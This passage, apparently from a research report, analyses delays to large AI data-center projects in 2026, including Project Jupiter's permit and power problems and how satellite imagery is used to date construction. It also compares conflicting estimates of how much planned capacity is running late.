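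The state first scheduled the air permit hearing for October 19, then moved it up to September 14, which worried environmental lawyers (Bowling 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September*). On August 23 the state Supreme Court paused the permit process (Davis 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*). In September the court rejected two challenges and let the process resume (KSFR 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*).

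In October, state staff noted that some estimates of pollution from the fuel-cell plant had doubled in recent modeling, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). Crews hadn't started building the power plant that month because the developers were waiting for the permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). In the latest report, on November 5, the state and the developers had both asked for a later hearing, the first time the developers had wanted to slow the permit down (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*). Jupiter still had no permit a year after the first application, while Crusoe got the same kind of permit in six days.

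### Project Jupiter: the conflicting dates

On September 24, 2026, reporters learned that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a contract clause excusing a company from obligations because of events beyond its control. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that Oracle is responsible for securing power under the contract and cannot terminate the lease. The notice lets Oracle pay the lower development-stage rent for longer. Oracle said the same day that the project "remains on our planned schedule". Wheatley's *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (2026) reports that Blue Owl said its financial commitments hadn't changed.

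| Who gave the date | When | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original public schedule | By early 2026 | On-site power in operation | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Oracle | June 2026 | Delivery to the customer | First half of 2027 |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | June 2026 | First power | 2029 |
| BNN Bloomberg | September 2026 | Data center online | 2028 |

Different milestones may explain some of this conflict, since Oracle could have planned to hand over the first hall in early 2027 and finish the campus in 2028. But neither date fits with first power in 2029, which Knuhtsen and colleagues based on the full federal review of the pipeline. Oracle's notice is stronger evidence than its public statement. A company that was sure of having power on time would have little reason to send a notice, especially when the news could worry investors, and Oracle's shares did fall by about 4%.

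Oracle might still get some power before the pipeline is finished. In October it was considering trucking in gas, according to *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). Oracle already does this at a site near Salt Lake City, at about four times the price of pipeline gas, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026).

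The extra cost of trucking gas probably wouldn't stop Oracle. The pipeline would carry 400 billion Btu of gas a day to generate 2.45 gigawatts, or about 6.8 million Btu per megawatt-hour. If pipeline gas costs $3 per million Btu, trucking adds $9 per million Btu, or about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 needs at most about 1.3 kilowatts including cooling, so trucking adds at most about 8 cents an hour to the cost of running a chip that rents for about $2.40 an hour.

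The number of trucks is a bigger problem. If each carries 400 million Btu, the full campus would need 1,000 deliveries a day. A tenth of the campus would need 100, which is at least conceivable. Trucks could therefore fuel the first hall but not the full campus, and the site would still need an air permit.

### What a delay costs

Newkirk and colleagues value a delay by what the idle chips could have earned at an H100 rental price of $2.40 an hour:

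cost of delay = number of GPUs × $2.40 × hours of delay

A year's delay to 100,000 GPUs, which need about 131 megawatts in their model, costs $2.1 billion. At the same rate, delaying one gigawatt by a year costs about $16 billion, which helps explain why developers pay so much for on-site power. If gas plants add $8 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt, as Cleanview's figures suggest, they pay for themselves by letting the site open six to eight months earlier.

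The same arithmetic favors solar power, even though it is expensive. Grid electricity in Houston costs 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 21 cents less than solar in West Texas, which saves roughly $2,000 per GPU each year. But each year of waiting for power costs $21,000 per GPU, so the cheaper grid electricity takes about ten years to make up for a one-year delay. With all these costs included, solar was the cheapest option in 85% of the American locations the model covered, or about 55% if gas plants took three years to complete instead of four.

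These results depend on some generous assumptions. The model treats the GPUs as idle throughout construction, but a developer facing a five-year wait wouldn't buy them in the first year. The $16 billion figure is more useful for an unexpected delay just before a site opens, when the chips are already on their way, though even then the owner may be able to install them elsewhere. The grid waits of 2.5 to 5 years come from queues for power plants, because there is no good data on queues for large users. The model also assumes that developers can find enough land for solar panels without delay. On the other hand, $2.40 may be too low in late 2026, when Nvidia says customers are renewing contracts for Hopper chips at up to twice the original price.

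Public evidence of idle chips is thin. The clearest report is Satya Nadella's remark in late 2025 that Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in, but he didn't say how many or for how long. At Jupiter, the reports describe buildings, not chips, waiting for power. With accelerators scarce in 2026, Oracle could probably use its chips elsewhere, which would reduce both its own loss and the world's loss of compute.

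### How much capacity will still be waiting in 2030

Qu and colleagues estimate that 10% to 15% of the world's data-center capacity will still face connection delays in 2030, even after utilities expand local grids and developers generate some of their own power. They combined four scenarios for data-center growth with nine for climate policy. The amount of delayed capacity depended heavily on climate policy, because more wind and solar power left less room on the grid for new users.

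The share of new capacity that has to wait is probably higher than 10% to 15%, since sites already running are connected. Qu and colleagues cite a forecast that data centers' electricity use will grow from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030, so a little over half of the 2030 total would be new. If capacity grows in the same proportion, 18% to 27% of the new capacity would be late. The share for AI sites could be lower, because the estimate covers all data centers and AI companies can pay more than most to avoid the queue.

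Companies could also build where power is already available. In the model, this brought more than 95% of the delayed capacity online, mostly by moving it to places such as Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula. That is realistic for training, which doesn't need to be near users, but governments and customers may object to having their computing done abroad.

### Checking a power date

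These documents are listed roughly in the order in which a project obtains them:

1. Study results for the grid connection. Check whether the first phase depends on a new transmission line.
2. A signed interconnection agreement, with megawatts and a date for each phase. A place in the queue is not a substitute.
3. For on-site generation, a final air permit that covers the equipment the developer now plans to use.
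4. A gas supply contract, plus land rights and federal approval for any new pipeline.
5. Orders for transformers and generators, with delivery dates.
6. Recent photographs or satellite images of the substation or power plant itself. Finished data halls don't count.
7. The utility's notice of energization or, for on-site power, test results under load.

In early November 2026, Project Jupiter lacked the third document, had no clear route for its pipeline and hadn't started building the power plant. Oracle's date of the first half of 2027 therefore looks very unlikely, and the chance that any hall runs AI chips by then is perhaps 5%. That chance rises to perhaps 60% by the end of 2028, because trucks could supply the first hall if the state grants the permit. The chance that the full campus is running by the end of 2028 is no more than 15%.

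The difference between one hall and the full campus matters for compute forecasts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September, projects that the campus will have about 5.1 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2028, more than four times what Colossus 2 had in late November 2026. If the developers have a permit and have started installing fuel cells by mid-2027, a forecaster should raise the odds for 2028. If the hearing hasn't taken place by then, 2029 is the better estimate for first power.

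## How to judge a data center's construction schedule

Outsiders can check a data center's schedule more easily than a chip process's because most of the construction is visible from above. In November 2025 Epoch AI named five American sites that it expected to pass one gigawatt by July 2026, and all five missed their projected months.

### How outsiders date construction

Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits, company statements and sometimes drone video. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are blurry but frequent, and they show when crews clear land and finish roofs. Sharper commercial images come at irregular intervals and show details such as the fans on cooling units. From this evidence, Epoch AI dates three milestones:

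1. Construction start: the first visible land clearing or building work, or a permit that shows it.
2. First operation: by default, 150 days after the roof is finished, to allow for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits until there is evidence of it.
3. One gigawatt: the earliest point at which the site's facility power reaches that level, even if much of the campus is unfinished.

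Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead covers heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in a permit works out to about 212 megawatts. But the method depends on recognizing the equipment. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so their dates are based more on roofs and backup generators.

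For sites that set a size record, Epoch AI expects its estimated operating date to be within three months of the true date 80% of the time, and its compute estimate to be within a factor of 1.3. For other sites, the ranges are six months and a factor of 1.5. A two-month slip in this data could therefore be measurement error.

The 150-day rule also looks too short for later buildings on a big campus. At Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, Epoch AI's dates imply gaps of about 180 to 270 days between the last roof in a group of buildings and first operation. For Buildings 17 and 18, the rule gave a first operation date of June 2026. A June image showed generators and cooling still under construction, so Epoch AI added four months to that date.

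### How long five sites took

These dates are Epoch AI's, and the months in brackets count from the start of construction.

| Site | Construction start | First operation | One gigawatt or full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | April 2024 | August 2024 (4 months) | Still below 1 GW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 (16 months) | 1 GW in March 2026 (25 months) |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | 1 GW around November 2026 (29 months) |
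| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | 1 GW by mid-June 2026 (15 months) |
| Denton, Texas | November 2024 | May 2025 (7 months) | 262 MW of IT power by July 2026 (20 months) |

The capacity running at "first operation" varies widely between data centers. It was 8 megawatts of IT power at Denton, 103 at Abilene and 398 at New Carlisle.

### Abilene: a fast start and late later buildings

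Crusoe began construction of the first two buildings at OpenAI's Abilene site in September 2024 and announced a year later that they were running. Cleanview had never measured a faster build, but only one of the buildings may have been ready that quickly. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates Building 2 to late December 2025, because a September image still showed trucks and construction equipment beside it.

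Crusoe started on the other six buildings in March 2025. Its permits listed March 2026 as the completion date for Buildings 3 and 4, so the plan depended on crews repeating the record 12-month build time while working on three times as many buildings. In November 2025, Crusoe expected to complete the whole campus by mid-2026, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*.

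Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reported that buildings 3 and 4 still weren't online in June 2026. On September 10, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, so buildings 3 and 4 were between two and five months late.

At Abilene, parked cars turned out to be a better guide to which buildings were running than finished exteriors. On April 17, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were running. Epoch AI took this to mean IT power in the first two buildings and cut its estimate to 0.3 gigawatts. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from outside in March, but fewer cars were parked next to them than next to the first two.

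In the same review, Epoch AI's *Changelog* moved the date for the last two buildings from July to November 2026. The new date came from comparing photographs. In March, Building 8 looked roughly the way Building 3 had looked seven months before its own estimated opening. In September, Oracle gave no date for those buildings. If November is right, the full campus was about four months late.

Nobody outside the companies seems to have confirmed the November date. On November 1, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log, raised its figure for Abilene from 764,000 to 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and labeled the change "buildout progress". Epoch AI had estimated that date in advance, and the latest satellite image on Abilene's page was from July. It's worth checking whether a "current" figure in the database comes from an observation or from a projected date that has passed.

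### New Carlisle: steadier progress on grid power

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* tracks an 18-building site where Amazon runs its own chips for Anthropic. Amazon brought the buildings into service in groups of seven, four, five and two. The third group raised the site's IT power to 910 megawatts, or about 1.1 gigawatts of facility power, in March 2026. Cleanview's separate satellite analysis also showed the site passing one gigawatt that month.

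The individual dates are less certain than this suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the first seven buildings started running in June 2025 because their roofs had been finished for more than five months by then. Amazon did not confirm until October that about 500,000 chips were running. The site may therefore have started up to four months later than the table shows, but its lead over Abilene in March 2026 was much too large for that to matter.

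### Colossus: existing buildings and gas turbines

OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* repeats the claim that xAI built its first Colossus cluster "from scratch in 122 days". The speed is credible, since Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, and has the first chips running by August 11. But xAI converted a former Electrolux building, so the 122 days are a poor benchmark for a project that also has to put up the building.

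Colossus 2 also began next to an existing building. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI cleared land in February 2025 and had about 110,000 GPUs running by October. It put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. By May 2026 the site had about 1.3 gigawatts of generating capacity, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*.

Elon Musk announced in early 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. The site probably passed a gigawatt between April and mid-June. A build of 14 to 15 months would be longer than the 12 months xAI had projected from start to one gigawatt, but still the fastest in the table. A securities filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, gives chip counts for each stage,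 so these dates are better supported than most.

### Denton: a landlord's delay and a tenant's revenue

A data center hall can fill with chips quickly once it is ready. Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company, is converting its site in Denton, Texas, into a data center for CoreWeave, which probably uses it to serve OpenAI. In November 2025 the site had received only "a few racks", according to internal messages described in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). By the end of December, CoreWeave had installed more than 16,000 GPUs there, over 2,000 of them in a single day.

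CoreWeave's executives blamed setbacks at partners and other factors outside the company's control. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that rain and wind had held up concrete work for about 60 days and that design changes had caused further delay.

In November 2025 the delay led CoreWeave to cut its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion. CoreWeave blamed a developer that was behind schedule. The midpoint of the forecast fell by about 3%, but CoreWeave's shares fell about 16% the next day. The company said the affected customer had agreed to later delivery dates, so most of the revenue was postponed rather than lost.

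A landlord's figures for billable power can overstate how much compute its tenant has installed. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* records that Core Scientific could bill for 67 megawatts at the end of December, enough for about 65,000 H100-equivalents. CoreWeave had installed 16,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to about 40,000 H100s, or roughly 60% of what that power could support.

### Oracle's postponements and the Abilene expansion

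In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of labor and material shortages. Oracle said there had been no delays to any site it needed to meet its contractual commitments. Both statements could be true if the contracts allowed later dates than Oracle's internal plan. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI projected completion in the last quarter of 2028 for four other Stargate sites where Oracle will own the chips. That fits Bloomberg's account, but it doesn't show that Oracle ever planned to finish them in 2027.

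In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. OpenAI said it would put the extra capacity elsewhere. Tom's Hardware quotes Oracle's response that the existing site "remains on schedule" and that any claim of delay to its planned capacity was inaccurate. Oracle's statement is hard to reconcile with the permits and with Crusoe's mid-2026 target, unless Oracle meant contract dates that it hasn't published.

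Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site, where Epoch AI expected the first capacity in September 2027. The expansion is canceled in a forecast of OpenAI's compute, but in a forecast of the world's compute it has mostly just changed tenants. Counting both Microsoft's site and OpenAI's original plan would count the same capacity twice.

The next Oracle site to watch is in Shackelford County, about 20 kilometers from Abilene. The developer, Vantage, promised to hand the first building to the tenant in late 2026, but chips may start running later. A mid-April image showed crews working on the roof, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* listed no power online in July. If the crews finished the roof by June and the fit-out takes six to nine months, as it did for New Carlisle's later buildings, the first chips would start between December 2026 and March 2027. The site also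 depends on its own gas plant, which could cause further delay, so there is perhaps an even chance that any chips are running by the end of March.

### Testing Epoch AI's projections

Epoch AI based its November 2025 projections on construction progress and permits. The table compares those projections with Epoch's later site histories and its totals from late November 2026. Slips are measured from the last day of the projected month.

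| Site | Projected to pass 1 GW | Later estimate | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | By mid-June 2026 | Up to 3.5 months |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville (Atlanta) | March 2026 | Probably not by late November | About 8 months or more |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | Probably not by late November | About 6 months or more |
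| Abilene | July 2026 | Around November 2026 | About 3 months |

The median slip is about three and a half months, on projections made only three to nine months ahead. Some of that slip comes from changes in measurement. Epoch AI had called Fayetteville a borderline case, and the site's 636 megawatts of IT power correspond to roughly 760 to 890 megawatts of facility power. The site may have finished on time but be smaller than Epoch AI first thought. At Prometheus, Epoch AI stopped counting several buildings in April 2026 after learning that they weren't for AI. It put the site's IT power at 471 megawatts in an October update and 676 megawatts in late November.

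The projections of compute were more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. It has since raised its estimate from the 1,112,000 it listed for much of the year to 1,475,000, about 5% above the projection. Colossus 2 was late to reach one gigawatt, but it had the rest of the year to catch up. The projection for the first phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin was also close. That phase was expected to open in March and is estimated to have opened in mid-April. The projection for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana can't be tested yet, because Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 5.2 million H100-equivalents for late 2029.

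### What separates punctual sites from late ones

Developers with more experience seem more likely to finish on schedule. SemiAnalysis considers speculative megaprojects by inexperienced developers the most likely to slip. Amazon had built many data centers before New Carlisle, while Crusoe had never built a large one before Abilene and Core Scientific had been a bitcoin miner. But xAI was also new to building data centers, and it built faster than any of them. Amazon also published few dates for New Carlisle, so the site's good record is measured mainly against Epoch AI's projections, and Amazon may have missed internal targets.

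A repeated design makes a schedule easier to trust, because the builder has already found the problems. Amazon's buildings are so alike that Epoch AI identified a site in Mississippi by comparing it with the one in Indiana. Abilene's eight buildings also share a design, but the later ones still ran late. Starting six at once probably cancelled much of the benefit of repetition. The construction method also matters. SynMax, which sells satellite analysis, found that Meta's use of fabric structures produced the fastest project in its 2025 data, although Meta's average build was slower than the industry's. Meta's Prometheus site uses these structures and still appears to have missed its target date for reaching one gigawatt.

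Ordering equipment early removes one cause of delay. xAI had turbines and chillers on site before the first Colossus 2 cluster started. According to Cleanview, Crusoe ordered its first ten turbines in December 2024 and finished its 360-megawatt power plant in January 2026. Buildings 3 and 4 were still late. The remaining work was probably inside the halls, where it depends on electricians and pipefitters.

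About 7,000 tradespeople were coming to Abilene each day in late 2025. Microsoft's expansion and Shackelford are close enough to need many of the same workers, so their schedules aren't independent of each other or of Abilene's last buildings.

Local consent matters most before construction starts. Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank plans a small Stargate site, has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed the Stargate site in Michigan. Permit disputes over on-site power can continue long after construction has started, as they have at Project Jupiter and the Nebius site in New Jersey.

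### Warning signs in the order they appear

1. When the company announces the site, the developer has never finished one of similar size, or its plan repeats a record time with more buildings.
2. During permitting, residents or officials contest the zoning or the air permit, or the filings give later completion dates than the press release.
3. After land clearing, months pass without foundations or steel.
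4. Three or four months after the roof is finished, chillers or generators are still missing. First operation within 150 days is then unlikely.
5. The halls have their cooling, but the substation or power plant is incomplete.
6. The building looks finished, but construction vehicles remain and few cars are parked outside. Add at least two months.
7. The company reports part of the site as delivered and stops giving a date for the rest.
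8. The tenant cuts its revenue forecast or asks for chips elsewhere. By then the delay has usually lasted months.

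## How many data-center projects are late

About half of the American data-center capacity due between September 2025 and June 2026 missed its date, according to SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* The total capacity that opened was still within about 10% of the amount due, because sites that weren't on the original list also opened. Other published figures for the share that is late range from 12% to 90%, mostly because analysts counted different projects and defined "late" differently.

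### What each count measured

The most widely repeated estimate comes from the energy research firm Sightline Climate. In February, its analyst Olivia Wang (2026) estimated in *Data center outlook* that 30% to 50% of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 was unlikely to open by the end of the year. In April, the Financial Times used data from the analytics group SynMax to report that almost 40% of American projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. SynMax expected major projects to be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy told the Financial Times that their sites were on schedule.

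Other counts measured different things. The data firm GlobalData found that 90% of projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction (MEED, *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*, 2026). The Register reported that the bank Jefferies compared the American capacity due in 2026 with the amount under construction. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) recorded setbacks at projects outside the United States. In October the Financial Times cited a regulatory-data firm's tally of troubled American projects, according to the Korean news site iNews24.

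| Count | Date | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | February 2026 | About 140 sites over 50 MW, worldwide, due in 2026 | Capacity unlikely to open by year-end | 30–50% |
| SynMax | April 2026 | US projects due in 2026 | Projects likely to be over three months late | About 40% |
| GlobalData | June 2026 | 583 projects announced in 2025 | Projects not yet in construction | 90% |
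| Jefferies | June 2026 | 24 GW due in the US in 2026 | Capacity not under construction | 50% |
| Richardson and colleagues | Data to third quarter of 2024 | 775 projects outside the US | Projects with a publicly reported setback | 12% |
| Regulatory-data firm | October 2026 | Large US projects | Projects delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026 | At least 47 |

Only the first two are estimates of how many projects will miss their dates. GlobalData's 90% doesn't measure delay. GlobalData says an AI data center takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build, so most projects announced in 2025 would still have been in planning in June 2026 even if they were on time. GlobalData has better evidence of delay in the older projects it tracks, since 149 of those announced in 2023 still hadn't started construction. It doesn't say how many were announced that year, so the rate can't be calculated.

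The 12% figure is probably too low because Richardson and colleagues could record only publicly reported setbacks and stopped collecting data before the shortages of 2025 and 2026. Their sample also includes supercomputers and government clouds. The regulatory-data firm's count of 47 late projects is probably too high because it includes projects that officials refused to approve. There is also no total to compare it with.

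Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) gives an estimate close to Sightline's. It comes from a research program funded by Marex, a financial firm with a large commodities business. It warns that commodity markets are pricing in announced data centers that may never be built.

Sightline also has data on what happened in 2025, which is more useful than a forecast. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that nearly 6 gigawatts opened that year and that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due were late. Wang, however, describes the 26% as a share of capacity rather than of projects, and adds that another 10% of projects moved their dates back "without much notice". The two figures can be added to get 36% only if both are shares of the same total.

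### Why Sightline's gigawatts differ between reports

Sightline's estimate covers 16 gigawatts worldwide, but many American articles give 12. According to Futurism's *Cancel Culture*, the smaller number is the US portion, which Bloomberg used in April.

| Scope | Due | Under construction | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2026 | 16 GW | 5 GW | 11 GW |
| United States, 2026 | 12 GW | 4 to 5 GW | 7 to 8 GW |
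| United States, 2027 | 21.5 GW | 6.3 GW | 15.2 GW |

The middle row has a range because Futurism reports that a third of the 12 gigawatts, or 4 gigawatts, was under construction, while Knuhtsen and colleagues give about 5 gigawatts. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* reports that most of the 5 gigawatts under construction worldwide was in the United States, so either figure could be right.

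Some of the other differences are mistakes. TechSpot applied the worldwide figures to the United States and wrote that 16 gigawatts, instead of 11, showed no sign of progress. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) applied the 30% to 50% range to the number of projects instead of their capacity. Several headlines said that half the projects were "delayed or canceled", but Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations by February.

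In June, Zou and Taylor, in *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, announced that Sightline had been renamed Currence. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported a Currence estimate in July. It repeats Sightline's earlier estimate, with the same 777 projects and the same 30% to 50%, so it is not independent evidence. Its figure of 5 gigawatts under construction dates from the winter. Zou and Taylor also say that roughly half of announced American capacity will never be built. That is a separate claim about every future year, and it could be true even if every 2026 project opened on time.

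Sightline's numbers also don't fit together well. Sightline Climate (2026) gives a typical construction time of 12 to 18 months, so if 11 of the 16 gigawatts hadn't been started by February, nearly 70% of the capacity should have been late, not the 30% to 50% it predicted. Its prediction implies that 8 to 11 gigawatts would open, which is 3 to 6 more than it found under construction. Either Sightline expected some very fast builds, or it suspected that crews had already started on sites its database listed as only announced.

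### The case that the forecasts barely moved

Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, argue that Sightline's list leaves out much of the capacity under construction. By their satellite count, the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves in the United States, excluding what other developers were building for them. BloombergNEF's count was also much higher than Sightline's. Arnold, in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, puts worldwide construction at over 23 gigawatts, though that includes sites due after 2026.

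They also object to counting some projects that are probably on the list. Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images showed no work there, and the company's website had little on it beyond a contact button. In San Marcos, Texas, the developer Cloudburst promised 50 megawatts in 2026 as the first part of a 1.2-gigawatt site, but some public estimates counted all 1.2 gigawatts as due that year. A count that treats these as 2026 projects will show a lot of delay, even though nobody who had checked the sites would have expected the capacity that year.

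SemiAnalysis puts such projects in 2028 or later, so its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed little in the six months to June. The forecast moved by about 1% for data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for capacity they lease from developers. Knuhtsen and colleagues agree that real projects are delayed and describe several that were, but they argue that these are too small a part of the total to change it much.

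The argument also explains why cancellations have done little harm to equipment makers. A developer that drops a project before ordering transformers has no order to cancel. If a project fails after ordering them, the next buyer in a queue of three or four years takes its place.

Independent evidence supports the idea that public lists are full of risky projects. According to CFA UK, BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data center were behind 52 of the 100 largest American projects, and that those 52 projects total 87 gigawatts. Sightline also found that smaller and newer developers had the most delays.

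But a stable forecast can still be wrong. SemiAnalysis's forecast appears to cover all capacity at the end of the year, including data centers that opened long ago. If that total were 30 gigawatts and 10 of them were new, a 1% revision would be 0.3 gigawatts, or 3% of the new capacity. Faster work at some sites can also offset delays at others. Knuhtsen and colleagues count their forecast of 1.7 gigawatts for CoreWeave by the end of 2026 as a success, but in June it had only matched the company's own forecast.

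SemiAnalysis sells the model that its article praises, and the article ends at a paywall. SynMax sells satellite tracking to investors and energy companies, so it gains when published dates look unreliable. It used the Financial Times article in an advertisement, *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did*, which offers readers a product demonstration.

### How half a pipeline can be late without changing a forecast

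Suppose developers promise to open 20 gigawatts of data-center capacity in 2026. In January, 12 gigawatts are under construction and the other 8 have only been announced. One analyst accepts the promises and forecasts 20 gigawatts for the year. Another forecasts 10, because she expects 10 of the 12 gigawatts under construction to open on time and the announced projects to open in 2028.

| Status in January | Promised for 2026 | Second analyst's forecast | Opened in 2026 |
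|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 12 GW | 10 GW | 9.8 GW |
| Announced only | 8 GW | 0 GW | 0 GW |
| Total | 20 GW | 10 GW | 9.8 GW |

Two analysts can describe the same 20 gigawatts of data-center capacity differently and both be right. The first reports that 51% of the capacity is late, while the second lowers the forecast by 2% and sees little reason for concern. Of the capacity under construction, 18% was late, and the second analyst's forecast held up because it had allowed for almost exactly that much delay. A small revision to a forecast therefore doesn't show that projects are meeting their promised dates.

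### What has opened so far

SynMax has published the best comparison of promised and actual openings. It went back to the list that its partner, the data firm IIR Energy, had on September 8, 2025. The list had 168 American projects, totaling 11 gigawatts, due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 gigawatts opened on time. About 10 gigawatts opened across the whole market, and SynMax attributes 5.3 of them to projects that IIR added later. (The two parts add up to slightly more than 10, so at least one of the figures is rough.)

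Half the listed capacity missed its promised dates, which supports Sightline's and SynMax's warnings about such dates. The extra 5.3 gigawatts support SemiAnalysis's complaint about incomplete lists. Large data centers usually take more than ten months to build, so crews must already have been working on much of that capacity when IIR drew up its list. The total was close to 11 gigawatts mainly because two large errors, the late capacity and the unlisted capacity, nearly cancelled out.

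SynMax could tell in advance which opening dates were unlikely to be met. It had estimated an earliest and a median opening date for each project from satellite images of the work so far. Twelve projects had promised dates before SynMax's earliest estimate. All of them except a 30-megawatt building were late, and the group's average delay was 282 days. In a wider group of 100 projects with dates before SynMax's median, 66 appear to have been late. Those 66 held 5.2 of the 5.5 gigawatts that missed their dates. The 68 projects outside that group held the other 0.3 gigawatts or so, which was 9% of their capacity.

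Those 66 projects are 39% of the 168, close to the 40% that SynMax gave the Financial Times. Late projects made up 50% of the capacity, so they were larger than average.

Some of the apparent delay may come from out-of-date records. SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 Operational* describes a converted bitcoin mine in Texas that started running in early July 2026. At the end of that month, IIR still listed the site's opening date as November 30.

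As of early December, nobody appeared to have published a full-year count for 2026, so the forecasts made in January can't be fully tested yet.

| Source | When | New US capacity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' targets, as SynMax reported them | January 2026 | 22.6 GW |
| SynMax | January 2026 | At most 18.6 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, as SynMax read its chart | June 2026 | 21 GW |
| SynMax | After June 2026 | 14 to 16 GW |

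The January figures come from SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress*, which projected a shortfall of at least 4 gigawatts for 2026. SynMax says in *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* that it has made the same forecast since January, but its earlier posts were less exact. *Using Vulcan to Cut Through the Data Center Hype*, for example, gives 17 gigawatts.

The openings up to June favor the lower forecasts. Developers opened ten gigawatts in just under ten months, a pace of about 12 a year, or 6 in the first half of 2026. To reach 14 to 16 gigawatts for the year, they would have to open 8 to 10 in the second half. Reaching 21 would take 15, about two and a half times the earlier pace. Some acceleration is likely, because developers often promise to open sites by the end of the year and work toward that date, but 21 gigawatts looks unattainable. SemiAnalysis may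 be counting Canadian sites or using a different definition of "online", so the gap between the two firms' forecasts could be smaller than it looks.

Between 12 and 16 gigawatts would be 29% to 47% below the developers' targets. That shortfall is close to the range Sightline predicted, though its forecast covered a different, worldwide list of projects. Sightline's gigawatt figures are a poor measure of total supply. Its prediction implied 8 to 11 gigawatts worldwide in 2026, while SynMax counted about 10 in the United States alone in under ten months. For 2025, Jefferies put openings at 8.9 gigawatts, according to BTW's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*, while Sightline put them at nearly 6. Sightline excludes sites of 50 megawatts or less and anything announced before 2024, which probably explains part of the difference.

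Nothing in these results supports the claim that developers cancelled half of their 2026 capacity.

### How lateness depends on the stage of a project

SynMax says projects already under construction are advancing on schedule, and most delay comes before crews clear the land. SynMax seems to mean that construction is moving at a normal pace, because its own examples include buildings that will miss their promised dates. In April 2026 it described one with a half-finished shell and a promised opening date of June 30, but its median estimate was April 2027.

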